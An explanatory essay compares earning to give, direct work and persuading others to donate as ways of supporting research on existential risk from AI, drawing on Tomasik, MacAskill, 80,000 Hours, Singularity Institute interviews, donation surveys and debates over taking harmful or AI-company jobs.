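# Earning to give, direct work or persuading others to donate: three ways to support research on existential risk from AI

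## The three routes and where the comparison came from

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Technical researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to find out how the systems work internally, and to test them for dangerous abilities. Policy researchers study laws, standards and international agreements that might reduce the risk. Someone who wants more of this research can take a well-paid job and donate much of the pay (earning to give), do the research or work that supports it (direct work), or persuade other people to donate (donor recruitment). The comparison between these routes took shape around 2010, when the field consisted of a few small organisations with very little money.

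### Who does the research, and who pays

The field is still small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count published on the Effective Altruism Forum, put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, advocacy and related work. They work at nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and at university groups, AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These numbers are rough. An academic objected in the comments that the count covers people at AI safety organisations and so misses many who do the same work elsewhere. An employee of one Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 workers listed for it belonged in the count. Only three of the technical organisations listed date from before 2014: the company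 DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (FHI), and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Companies and governments pay their own researchers, so donations matter most to nonprofits and some university work, where there is often nothing to sell. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, gives the example of public data on trends in AI, which governments and newspapers use but companies have little commercial reason to produce. Safety research also benefits people who never paid for it. Economists call such things public goods, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Singer, Bello and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety as one.

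In *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, an early discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant supposed that 1,000 activists together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 20 per cent. The average activist then adds a hundredth of a percentage point. (The participant mistakenly divided by 10,000 and got a tenth of that.) They reasoned that nobody would give up a comfortable life to improve their own prospects by so little, so the work has to rely on people who care about other people's prospects. Such people have been scarce among large donors. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024, though it made the comparison to attract more funders.

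### One person, three routes

Ruth, an invented example, is a programmer with a good mathematics degree. A software company offers her a job that would let her donate $60,000 a year, and a research nonprofit offers her a post. She could also keep her present job and spend her evenings persuading friends and colleagues to donate. She could combine these options, but her time is limited.

To compare the routes, Ruth needs to know the counterfactual impact of each, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not. Suppose she would produce ten useful results a year in the nonprofit's job and the runner-up would have produced eight. Her taking the job then adds only two results a year. The runner-up's eight out of ten measures Ruth's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the job about as well.

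If Ruth earns to give instead, and another research post costs $120,000 a year, her $60,000 pays for half of one. The next candidate in line would produce six results a year in that post, so she adds three. If she recruits donors who together give $60,000 a year but would have given $40,000 of it anyway, she has caused $20,000 of donations, which pays for a sixth of a post, or one result a year.

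On these numbers, earning to give wins. But suppose the runner-up, having lost the post to Ruth, finds research work elsewhere and produces five results a year there. Together they produce fifteen results a year, where the runner-up alone would have produced eight, so Ruth adds seven by taking the job, and direct work wins easily. Or suppose another donor would have given half the money if Ruth had not. Her donation then adds only one and a half results, fewer than the two that direct work added in the original comparison. Ruth can look up the salaries, but she has to guess what the runner-up and the other donor would have done, and the ranking depends on those guesses.

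### From activism to existential risk

The idea that a person might do more good by donating their earnings than by doing direct work is older than any of the organisations above. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who gave away much of his own pay, cited a 2006 essay as the oldest statement of the idea he could find. A reader then pointed him to the philosopher Peter Unger, who had written in 1996 that many law professors ought to move to corporate firms and donate most of the higher income.

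The essay was Brian Tomasik's *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money* (2006). Tomasik started from his school club's fundraising pizza sales, which brought in about $150 for at least five to seven hours of members' time. A friend's father earned perhaps $100 an hour, and Tomasik wondered why the club did not simply ask the father for an hour and a half's pay. The essay's central argument is about replaceability. An advocacy group that hires Alice turns away someone who would have done much of the same work. Few people give away a large share of their income, so most of what a committed high earner donates would not otherwise have reached charity, and the money may pay for several posts, while Alice fills only one.

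Tomasik imagined a sector in which all the nonprofits rank applicants alike and have a fixed number of places. If Alice enters near the top, the runner-up for her post takes the next place down, and so on until the weakest successful applicant is displaced from the sector. Alice then adds the difference between herself and that last person, which may be much larger than the difference between herself and the runner-up. Tomasik thought this was an upper limit in practice, because someone better than the weakest may drop out instead, and a strong candidate may also command a higher salary and so leave less money for other hires.

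The same reasoning reduces the impact a donor can claim. In his example, a donor pays $40,000 for organisation X to hire Bob, who produces 1.3 units of value there. Without the money, Bob would have worked at organisation Y and produced 1.0. Y instead hires Chris, who produces 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing of altruistic value. The donation therefore raises the total from 1.0 to 1.9, a gain of 0.9 rather than 1.3. The cost can be higher when the person hired would otherwise have been a donor. Someone who takes a $25,000 salary from a charity, but would have given it $75,000 a year from a business career, costs the cause $100,000 a year.

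The current version of the essay includes revisions up to November 2019, so it may not reflect what Tomasik thought in 2006. It is much more qualified than its title. Tomasik advises people to earn and donate, or to persuade others to do so, when good charities are short of money. When money is plentiful and good charities are few, he advises working to build such charities. When the two are roughly in balance, he advises people to follow their comparative advantage. He makes an exception for new or fringe causes, where donors may find nobody to hire and have to do the work themselves.

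That exception is a problem for the way others soon used his argument. Tomasik's examples came mostly from animal and human-rights charities, which had more applicants than they needed, whereas research on AI risk was a very fringe cause. The LessWrong discussion opens with the question of how much less the "next person" would accomplish in a given job, and it recommends an essay on making money by "Alan Dawrst", the pen name Tomasik then used. One participant who saw no special talent in himself for the research planned to contribute money. Another urged a group of about thirty cooperating donors to take riskier careers, such as founding companies, because a group can tolerate many failures if a few members grow rich.

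Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010), a notice dated 26 June, announced a network for people who wanted relatively well-paid jobs and meant to donate substantial amounts, relative to income, to reducing existential risk. Recipients would include the Singularity Institute, FHI and the Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with existential risks. Members were to advise one another on careers, and someone already working at a large corporation might explain to a prospective donor how to apply there. The organisers hoped that members would eventually supply a substantial fraction of the recipients' funding, but they gave no target or membership figure. The network combined two of the routes from the start, since its members meant both to earn to give and to get others to do the same.

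The three-way comparison reached a wider public through a talk that William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd gave at Oxford in February 2011 on which careers do the most good. Todd described the talk in a June 2022 interview for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that grew out of it. MacAskill argued in the first half that earning to give could do far more good than working for a nonprofit. In the second half, which Todd said nobody remembered, he asked whether anything might do more good than earning to give. He suggested research, government policy and advocacy, and he included advocacy because a person can multiply their effect through other people.

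Some 20 to 25 people came, and perhaps six of them changed their careers completely, "depending on how you count it". That is a remarkable rate for a talk, but the figures come from one founder's memory eleven years later, and students who come to hear about high-impact careers are not a random sample. In November 2011 the new charity sought press coverage by claiming that bankers who donate could do more good than doctors or charity workers. It called the practice "professional philanthropy". Kaufman found that name misleading and asked for alternatives in August 2012, and Tomasik suggested "earning to give". According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *80,000 Hours*, the charity has put less weight on earning to give since about 2015 and more on direct work.

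### The Singularity Institute's advice in 2012

In January 2012 the young charity 80,000 Hours put the question to Luke Muehlhauser, director of the Singularity Institute, which stood to receive either the money or the workers. Muehlhauser had joined the institute the previous September. In *High impact interview 1*, the interviewer had philosophy postgraduates in mind and asked what proportion of those interested in existential risk could expect to find work at the institute or somewhere like it.

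Muehlhauser replied that the number of such organisations was growing, but that all of them were short of funds and jobs were hard to find. He did not give a proportion. He said that in most cases a skilled person could reduce the risk more by going into finance or software and donating than by working for one of these organisations. He said this was true "for multiple reasons" but did not list them.

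The interviewer later asked whether someone who would be about equally successful as a donor and as a trained researcher would help the institute more by donating or by doing research. Muehlhauser answered that the main limiting factor was funding. A second was that the people he most wanted might not exist. He was looking for mathematicians at the level of gold medallists in the International Mathematical Olympiad or the top ten in the Putnam, the leading North American university competition. His ideal team was "9 young John Conways", after the English mathematician, together with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. He also wanted a mathematically able manager who could lead the project as Oppenheimer had led his. He thought the project might cost as little as $5 million a year if the institute could find these people.

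For eleven people, that comes to about $450,000 each, including overheads. About eighty donors giving as much as Ruth could have paid for the whole team, so in 2012 a modest number of well-paid programmers could plausibly have funded the most ambitious project in the field. Far more money has since become available. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in a single year, and it complained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* of a shortage of people to find and judge projects.

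Muehlhauser's answer may deserve less weight, even for its own time, because he ran a charity that lived on donations, and the interviewer had told readers that one purpose of the series was to hear why donors should pick the interviewee's organisation. A conversation from eleven months earlier also makes the need for money look less pressing. In February 2011 the institute told GiveWell (2011), which evaluates charities for donors, that it was still laying the groundwork for a project to build a "Friendly AI", meaning an advanced AI that would be safe and beneficial. The project could cost several million dollars a year once the institute had the right groundwork and the right team, but nobody had yet assembled that team. GiveWell's interviewer took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking for a recommendation to new donors. Muehlhauser's advice to earn was sensible for the typical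 applicant, whom the institute could not afford and perhaps did not need. For the rare mathematician, his answer favoured direct work. He said that most young mathematicians of that class did not know that saving the world was a career option, and that he wanted to tell them.

Muehlhauser set out a fuller scheme that November in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a guide posted on LessWrong. It sorts contributions into meta-work, strategy work and direct work. Meta-work means gathering resources that will be useful whatever needs to be done, by making money, improving one's skills, or building a community or movement. Strategy work means finding out what needs to be done, for instance by asking whether advanced AI would be safer if it came sooner or later. Direct work means working on the problem itself. The three-way comparison uses "direct work" more broadly, to include writing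 strategy papers for a living. Earning and donor recruitment both fall under meta-work, and Muehlhauser wrote that the community needed "a lot more people" to make money for it.

The guide also supplies a reason for earning that is unrelated to a shortage of funds. Muehlhauser reported that most researchers were unsure which interventions would help, and his list of direct work includes opposing options, such as regulating the development of advanced AI or leaving it alone, and accelerating it or banning it. In the January interview, he had admitted to a nagging worry that his own work might be increasing the risk. Someone this uncertain has some reason to earn money first and decide how to use it later. Tomasik similarly observes that wealth keeps its value if one's moral or factual views change.

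But Muehlhauser also recognized that a donor can put off the choice forever. He advised people who contributed mostly to meta-work to also give a small sum, such as $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. He warned that people who gave only to meta-work for a while had a good chance of never getting beyond it. He based this on what he had seen around the Singularity Institute, but didn't say how many cases he had seen. He granted that a perfectly rational agent might not need the rule, but recommended it for humans.

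## Earning to give: what a donor's career buys

Someone who earns to give pays tax on a salary, covers living costs, donates much of what remains and chooses an organisation, which spends the money on research. The good that the donor does in a year is

yearly impact = yearly donation × marginal value of a dollar

where the marginal value of a dollar is the good done by one more dollar, given all the money already available. The donation depends on the donor's pay and self-control. The marginal value depends on the recipient and on what other donors do, so the donor can affect it only by choosing well.

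### From a salary to a research post

The standard worked example compares two salaries from 2012. In *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current guide, a Google software engineer earns $250,000 and donates half of it, while the head of a nonprofit earns $65,000. The engineer's donation could pay nearly two such nonprofit salaries and still leave him almost twice as much to live on as either nonprofit head. The engineer is Jeff Kaufman. In December 2022 he said that he and his wife, Julia Wise, had given about $2 million over 13 years, or roughly $150,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. About half of the total went to charities that GiveWell recommends rather than to AI research.

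The comparison leaves out tax. If the engineer pays 30 per cent tax on whatever he does not give away, he pays $37,500 and lives on $87,500. If he could not deduct his gifts, he would pay $75,000 and live on $50,000, only slightly more than the nonprofit head would keep after tax at the same rate. The $65,000 salary also makes the engineer's donation seem to buy more than it would. In the pay survey that 80,000 Hours cites for that figure, about 86 per cent of large nonprofits paid their heads more than $100,000, and an employer also has to pay for offices and insurance.

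MATS, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety research, has published its own cost per person. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (2025), a fundraising thread, that each additional fellow cost $40,800. The engineer's donation would pay for

$125,000 ÷ $40,800 ≈ 3.1 fellowship places a year.

Ruth's $60,000 donation would pay for one and a half places, though a place may cost more by now. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers fellows twelve weeks of housing, meals and travel, a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month of computing. A fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $62,000 in stipend and computing alone, and the engineer could then pay for only two. But his donation is in 2012 dollars, and a similar engineer may well earn more today.

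A full-time researcher costs more than a twelve-week fellow. The engineer pays for one researcher at the $120,000 a year assumed for Ruth's post, but for little more than a quarter of one at the $450,000 per person implied by Muehlhauser's plan for a team of elite mathematicians.

A fellowship place does not guarantee useful research. MATS reported that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, so three places might yield two or three people in the field. But MATS picks applicants who already want to do this work, and many would have entered the field without it. If half of them would have, the engineer adds slightly more than one person for each year of donations.

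He may add less than that, because MATS also said it was well funded by Coefficient Giving and wanted extra money partly to expand its two yearly programmes from 100 fellows to 120 each. Those forty places would cost about $1.6 million, or the donations of thirteen such engineers. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the places anyway, the engineers' donations free $1.6 million for it to spend on its next choice. The donations then do as much good as that next choice does, which could be much less than the fellowships do.

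### MacAskill's case for earning

William MacAskill also made the case from his 2011 Oxford talk in academic form, first in a draft, *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers* (2011), and then in a published paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). The published paper addresses only which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not whether anyone has a duty to choose it.

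The paper's example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or take a job paying an average of $150,000 a year and donate two-thirds of it. She would still live on $50,000, and her $100,000 donation would pay for two charity workers, one to take her place and one more. MacAskill concludes that she would make twice the difference by earning to give.

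This holds only if a charity worker costs half of what Sophie can give. MacAskill defends the pay gap by comparing charity officers, who start at about $32,000 and reach $100,000 at the most senior levels, with some financial careers, which start at about $50,000 and rise to hundreds of thousands or millions. He concedes that the gap between typical earners may be smaller than threefold, because a few very high incomes pull up the average. His argument is harder to apply to AI safety, because nonprofits have to compete for technical researchers who can earn good salaries in industry. If a researcher costs $120,000, Sophie's $100,000 pays for only five-sixths of one, so she no longer has an advantage from pay.

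MacAskill's second argument is that money can go to almost any cause, whereas a worker is limited to the jobs on offer. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries produce 60 times as much benefit as the median programme for the same resources. A donor can fund the best programme, but a doctor may get an offer only from a charity running a median one. In that case, even a donor who gives half the doctor's salary will save many times more lives.

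This argument is persuasive for global health, where researchers have measured the benefits of many programmes. Nobody has a comparable ranking of AI safety projects, so a donor cannot look up the best one. A person with a job offer from the organisation they would otherwise fund gains nothing from being able to fund it. A donation also could not have produced the elite mathematicians Muehlhauser wanted if they did not exist.

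The third argument is that a donor can redirect money more easily than a worker can change fields, which matters because people will learn things over a thirty-year career that change their view of which cause matters most. Suppose there is an even chance that in ten years some other project proves three times as valuable as the one that looks best today. From then on, a donor who can switch expects to do twice as much good per year as a worker who cannot (half of 1 plus half of 3). But most workers can switch, with some loss of output. If moving halves a worker's output, the worker who moves still does 1.5 times as much good as before, and the expected figure is 1.25. The donor therefore keeps an advantage, but a smaller one than if workers could not switch. Kaufman himself left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, where he first wrote software and later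 became the leader. 80,000 Hours also concedes that a good manager at a biosecurity nonprofit could probably move to one working on climate change.

MacAskill adds a fourth argument, replaceability. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. On these figures, she would do 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good by donating. He calls the figures conservative.

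These assumptions are not conservative for AI safety. If Sophie, whose donations fund five-sixths of a researcher, could have worked at the same organisation she funds, the factor of ten becomes one. Donating then does about 1.7 times as much good as working there if half of her work is replaceable. If only a tenth is replaceable, the figure is 0.93 and she should take the research job. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have given the money, though a large foundation might have paid for the same researcher. The paper says the argument works for almost any cause. This is loosely true because the same factors apply everywhere, but their values vary a great deal between causes and can change the size and even the direction of the result.

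Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher, had given a simpler reason to donate. His *Money* (2009) retells an old puzzle from economics about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could have worked an extra hour at the office and paid someone to work at the soup kitchen for five hours. He argues that societies get things done when people specialise and trade, and that people who care about a result use money to employ full-time specialists. He objects to the idea that someone who gives "mere money" must not care enough to get involved, because a donation represents all the hours spent earning it.

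He allows some exceptions. A lawyer who cannot get more paid work may as well volunteer, and a soup kitchen that needs legal advice should welcome a solid block of a lawyer's time. A Wikimedia volunteer offered a larger exception in the comments. Wikipedia has very few staff and hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and it needs a rich expert's knowledge more than the expert's money. Another commenter added that experts can contribute knowledge in five-minute pieces, which no employer could organise.

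The soup-kitchen argument is a good one against casual volunteering, because the lawyer is no better at serving soup than anyone else. But Ruth may be a better researcher than the people she could fund from her salary, and specialisation would then be a reason for her to do the research herself.

### How much career risk a donor should take

A person who earns for themselves has good reason to avoid large financial risks, since a second million dollars improves most lives much less than the first. But if a field spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, one person's donations hardly change how useful the next dollar is, so a donor can treat every dollar as almost equally valuable.

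Suppose Ruth can keep her job and donate $60,000 a year for five years, or $300,000 in all. She could instead found a company that would pay only her living costs for those five years. The company has a 90 per cent chance of leaving her nothing to give and a 10 per cent chance of a sale that lets her give $6 million. Her expected donation from the company is $600,000, twice what she would donate from her salary.

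If Ruth meant to keep the money, she should decline, even though the bet is a good one if she means to donate it. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, if Ruth already has $100,000 in savings, the company is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed gain of about $51,000, far less than the $300,000 she could save from her salary.

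The reasoning weakens when the winnings are large compared with what the cause can use. Suppose Ruth cares about a small research area that can use $2 million well, and that each dollar beyond that does a quarter as much good. Her $6 million is then worth $2 million + ($4 million × 0.25) = $3 million of ordinary donations. A 10 per cent chance of it is worth $300,000, so she no longer has a reason to prefer the company. A donor who can spread the money over several areas or several years can give more before each extra dollar starts to do less good.

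Whether donors succeed or fail together also matters. If the thirty cooperating donors of the early LessWrong discussion each founded a company like Ruth's and the outcomes were independent, they could expect three successes worth $18 million in total, with about a 4 per cent chance that all thirty failed. If all thirty depended on the same boom, there would be a 90 per cent chance of nothing and a 10 per cent chance of $180 million. The expected total is the same, but a research field cannot hire people in years when it has no money, and it may struggle to spend the money well if it all arrives at once.

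Something like this seems to happen with cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that in boom years the institute (the former Singularity Institute) has received substantial support from donors with crypto wealth. MIRI suspects that the fall in crypto prices in late 2025 reduced what they gave. About 50 individuals gave roughly $5,000 or more in the 2025 fundraiser, so a downturn that affects several of them at once can leave a noticeable gap. A donor who wants to take risks does more good by taking ones that other donors are not taking.

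### What people who earn to give actually donate

Most people who say they are earning to give donate far less than Kaufman did. The best data come from surveys of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the 2024 survey, 15 per cent of respondents named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from 10.2 per cent in 2022. But the number of respondents fell by about 40 per cent, to 2,078, so the number of them earning to give probably did not rise. The surveys are voluntary and include people who care about poverty, animals and many other causes besides AI.

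The 2024 survey had no question about how much people gave. The newest figures for this group are from the 2020 survey, in which the median person earning to give donated $2,000 a year, or 4.58 per cent of income. At that rate, paying for one MATS place would take twenty years. About 13 per cent of the group had given nothing, and only about 30 per cent had given a tenth of their income or more. Rethink Priorities' *Donations* puts the median for everyone in that survey at 2.14 per cent of income. The median person earning to give thus gave about twice as large a share of income as the median respondent, but far less than the 20 to 50 per cent of salary in 80,000 Hours' definition of the route.

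Donations vary widely around the median. About a fifth of those earning to give donated $20,000 or more, and among people who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014 the median gift was about $20,000, or a fifth of income. Donations across the whole movement are even more uneven. In 2018, according to Rethink Priorities, 1.3 per cent of the donors surveyed gave 57 per cent of the $16.1 million reported. A few large donors can therefore make earning to give look very productive in total while the typical person doing it contributes little.

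Some of the low donors may be just starting out. Many were students or new to the movement, and in an earlier survey Thomas found signs that some people were investing to give later. Thomas also followed 184 people through three surveys and found that their donations grew each year. But people who stop giving may also stop answering surveys, so the 184 are probably more committed to giving than average. The high figures for the 2009–2014 group have the same weakness.

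Others fall short of their own intentions. Giving What We Can asks members to pledge 10 per cent of their income, but the median pledger in one of the movement's surveys had given 7.22 per cent. Students and recent joiners may account for some of the gap. Expenses also grow with income and age. If Ruth's spending rises by $20,000 after she has a child and moves house, her donation falls by a third, from $60,000 to $40,000, unless her pay rises too. 80,000 Hours worried about this when it started. It now says that many people have stuck to their plans, though it knows most about those who stayed in touch with it. It recommends pledging in public, spending time with other donors, and choosing a workplace where colleagues are unlikely to find large donations strange.

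A donor can also give a lot to the wrong organisations. Kaufman could use GiveWell's research for about half of his gifts, but donors interested in AI have fewer advisers. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that fundraising and advice organisations, except Founders Pledge, do not work on AI risk, though several grantmakers, such as Longview Philanthropy, do.

A modest sum can achieve a lot if the donor has good judgment. In August 2023 four people used $143,000, slightly more than the engineer gives in a year, to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. It later merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund, which gives chosen individuals budgets for making grants, was raising money when it published this account, and it says it was looking at its successes. One of the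 four was Ryan Kidd, whose organisation, MATS, had trained people who founded Timaeus. A software engineer who chooses grants in the evenings will rarely know the applicants so well, and may do better to pass the money to someone who does.

### 80,000 Hours' current advice

80,000 Hours, the charity that made earning to give famous, now treats it mostly as a baseline. It advises readers to work out how much good they could do by donating and then look for something better, which it thinks most of them can find in research, policy, communication or building organisations. An earlier edition of its guide chapter *Which jobs help people the most?* said that only about 10 per cent of the people 80,000 Hours advised individually should earn to give. The current edition gives no percentage.

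80,000 Hours still recommends earning to give to people who are well suited to a high-earning job but not to other high-impact work. It also thinks this makes sense for people who have a family to support, who want to build skills in a company before moving to direct work, or who are very unsure which problem matters most. It says the job should do no significant harm. The charity is undecided about founding companies or trading in the hope of a fortune, because great wealth can tempt people to behave badly, as it thinks the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX illustrates. For this reason, it does not simply tell donors to maximise their expected earnings, even though they can take more financial risk than other people.

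It also says that earning to give suits causes short of money better than causes short of people. That advice may be out of date for a given cause, since 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists its main article on earning to give as last updated in March 2023, and AI safety funding has changed a great deal since then.

The charity suggests that someone in Ruth's position, who could donate perhaps $30,000 a year, ask the organisation whether it would prefer the money or her work. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it thought effective, they often said they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in donations to keep a key member of staff. Those answers concern people who had already proved their worth, and managers could name a large figure without having to give up any money. A better test would be whether an organisation offers a new applicant a job when it could have a real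 donation instead.

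## When the high-paying job does harm

Some well-paid jobs damage other people, and a donor who takes one has to subtract the damage from the good the donations do:

net yearly impact = (yearly donation × marginal value of a dollar) − harm the job adds

The last term is a counterfactual. If a trader's deals cost other people $70,000 a year, and the next applicant's deals would have cost them $60,000, the trader adds $10,000 of harm a year. Philosophers disagree about how far this argument excuses the trader. This matters a lot for AI safety, because some of the best-paid jobs open to someone like Ruth are at the companies building the AI she is worried about.

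### Whether a replacement excuses the harm

In his 2013 paper, MacAskill argues that a donor can often do better in a "morally controversial" career than in a harmless one that pays less. He means careers such as working for a petrochemical company or speculating on wheat, which may pay more because fewer people are willing to do them. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as killing for hire or dealing drugs.

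In MacAskill's first case, Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Its emissions harm everyone a little, but if she turned the job down, someone else would take it and the company would probably emit just as much. She might even reduce the emissions, since she cares about the harm more than the typical engineer does. So her taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help people. MacAskill compares her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save nineteen people by killing one who would have died anyway. Even Williams, who used the case to criticise utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably kill the one.

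The wheat speculator is harder to defend, because her trades hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill relies on the difference between harming people as a means and as a side effect. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he thinks her donations must do much more good than her trades do harm.

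*If you want to do the most good*, a blog post on practical ethics from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, objects that replaceability could justify anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as an equally qualified person is willing to do the job. MacAskill had already replied that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do a reprehensible job, and that doing it would discredit other donors. The post answers that people who do terrible things often think of themselves as good. It adds that reputation is a poor guide, since some people in Mexico and Colombia venerate drug dealers while bankers have lost much of their standing.

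In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that a hitman violates someone's rights directly, whereas a law-abiding banker at most contributes to harm that we might better blame on the system. The post's author replied with an example of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill. Together they kill him, and each has done something terrible. The example shows that sharing a harm doesn't remove responsibility for it, but the hitmen, unlike wheat traders, intend the death and coordinate to cause it.

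The post also suggests why donors may misjudge their own case. A donor can easily count the lives her donations save and take full credit for them, while the harm from her work is hard to measure and she shares the blame with thousands of colleagues. This is a good reason for suspicion even if only consequences matter. But the post gives no estimate of how much harm a typical banker does, as one commenter complained.

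Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, largely avoids the dispute. He thinks most careers are permissible and treats harmful ones as edge cases. He defends a narrower claim, that people have good moral reasons to prefer the better-paid of their permissible options if they will donate the difference. This is enough to defend Ruth's software job, but it doesn't settle whether a job at an AI company is permissible too.

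### Integrity

Williams invented another character, George, who is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous person will take the job and produce more of them. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this for the sake of argument but thinks that few donors are in George's position. Many young people have no deep commitment against finance or oil, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse. If her salary would pay for projects that reduce emissions by more than her work adds, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated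 at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx's research.

MacAskill's reply works for people who are committed to a result, but not for someone who thinks it is wrong to help build a dangerous technology whatever the overall result. No calculation about donations would show that she was wrong.

A job also differs from a single act like Jim's because it changes the person who does it. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry, since both shape who a person becomes. He concludes that nobody has a duty to pick the career that does the most good, although some careers are wrong in themselves and everyone should do a fair share to improve the world. This is compatible with MacAskill's paper, which leaves duty aside. On Cholbi's view, Ruth could turn down a high-paying job she would hate without doing anything wrong.

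MacAskill treats the effect on character as a practical risk. A donor who spends her days with wealthy colleagues may lose her ideals and keep the money. Besides a public pledge, he suggests a deed that legally binds her to give. The deed would protect the donations, but she could still come to underestimate the harm her employer does.

### How much larger the benefit should be

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, is much more cautious than his 2013 paper. It advises against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger than the harms. The job may damage the donor's character and the reputation of everyone associated with her. Her estimate of the benefits is also probably too high, because the option that looks best is often the one she has overestimated most. And she may be wrong that only consequences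 matter. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards that view.

The change is clearest in how the two works use the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. In 2013, MacAskill argued that anyone who objected to harmful careers had to explain why Schindler acted well. The later article presents him as an extreme case, acting in an emergency unlike almost anything a modern donor will face.

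80,000 Hours suggests, from its reading of the philosophical literature, that breaking an ordinary moral rule might be justified if the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harms. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and others might demand more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. These thresholds are rough impressions, but they are stricter than the formula above, under which a job is acceptable as soon as its benefits exceed its harms.

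The article applies this test to someone who earns $200,000 in finance and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. It estimates that a dollar to this charity does 80 times as much good as a dollar to a random American, so the donation is worth $4 million. It estimates the harm from an average finance job at about $70,000 a year. The benefits are about 57 times the harms, mostly because of the factor of 80.

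AI safety donors have no comparable figure. If a dollar of safety research did only as much good as a dollar given to a random American, the $50,000 donation would not make up for the $70,000 of harm. The research would have to be 1.4 times as valuable for the donor to break even, and 140 times as valuable to pass the hundredfold test. Many people who worry about extinction would put the value far above that, but their estimate would be a guess, whereas the malaria donor has trial data.

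### Jobs at AI companies

A donor who works for an AI company may add to the risk she is paying to reduce. This weakens the harm objection in one way. The wheat speculator hurts some people and helps others, but AI risk falls on everyone, so a large enough donation could leave each person safer than before. MacAskill makes the same point about people who offset more carbon than they emit. But people can measure their emissions, whereas nobody knows how much a year of AI research adds to the risk or how much a donation removes.

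80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes the main case against taking such a job, which is that most roles, including sales and human resources, help the company build more powerful AI sooner and so leave less time to make it safe. Some people who worry about AI risk would even pay people to leave AI work altogether. If it is worth paying a researcher to leave, donating part of her salary can hardly justify her staying, unless she donates more than it would cost to get her to leave.

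80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. A company that offers Ruth the job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. The high salaries also suggest that the companies are short of good people. MacAskill attributed high pay in controversial careers to people's reluctance to take them. To the extent that an AI company instead pays Ruth well because she is hard to replace, the salary that makes the job attractive to a donor is also evidence that she would speed the company up.

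Ruth also could not easily copy Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories inefficiently. Sophie could perhaps reduce her company's emissions and still be a good engineer. But if Ruth's job is to make AI models more capable, she can do less harm only by doing the job badly, and she would then probably lose the salary she meant to donate.

There are also arguments for working at these companies. Some of their jobs directly reduce risk, such as alignment research or protecting AI models from theft, and their safety researchers can use more powerful models and more computing power than most outsiders. Such a job may do no net harm, which would make the donations an added benefit. A careful company that stays ahead might also set safety standards that others copy. 80,000 Hours notes that slowing research now could make later progress more sudden, because the supply of computing power would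 keep growing meanwhile. The donations can also be unusually large. One Anthropic employee has said that the company matches gifts of equity, and that relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half of their shares.

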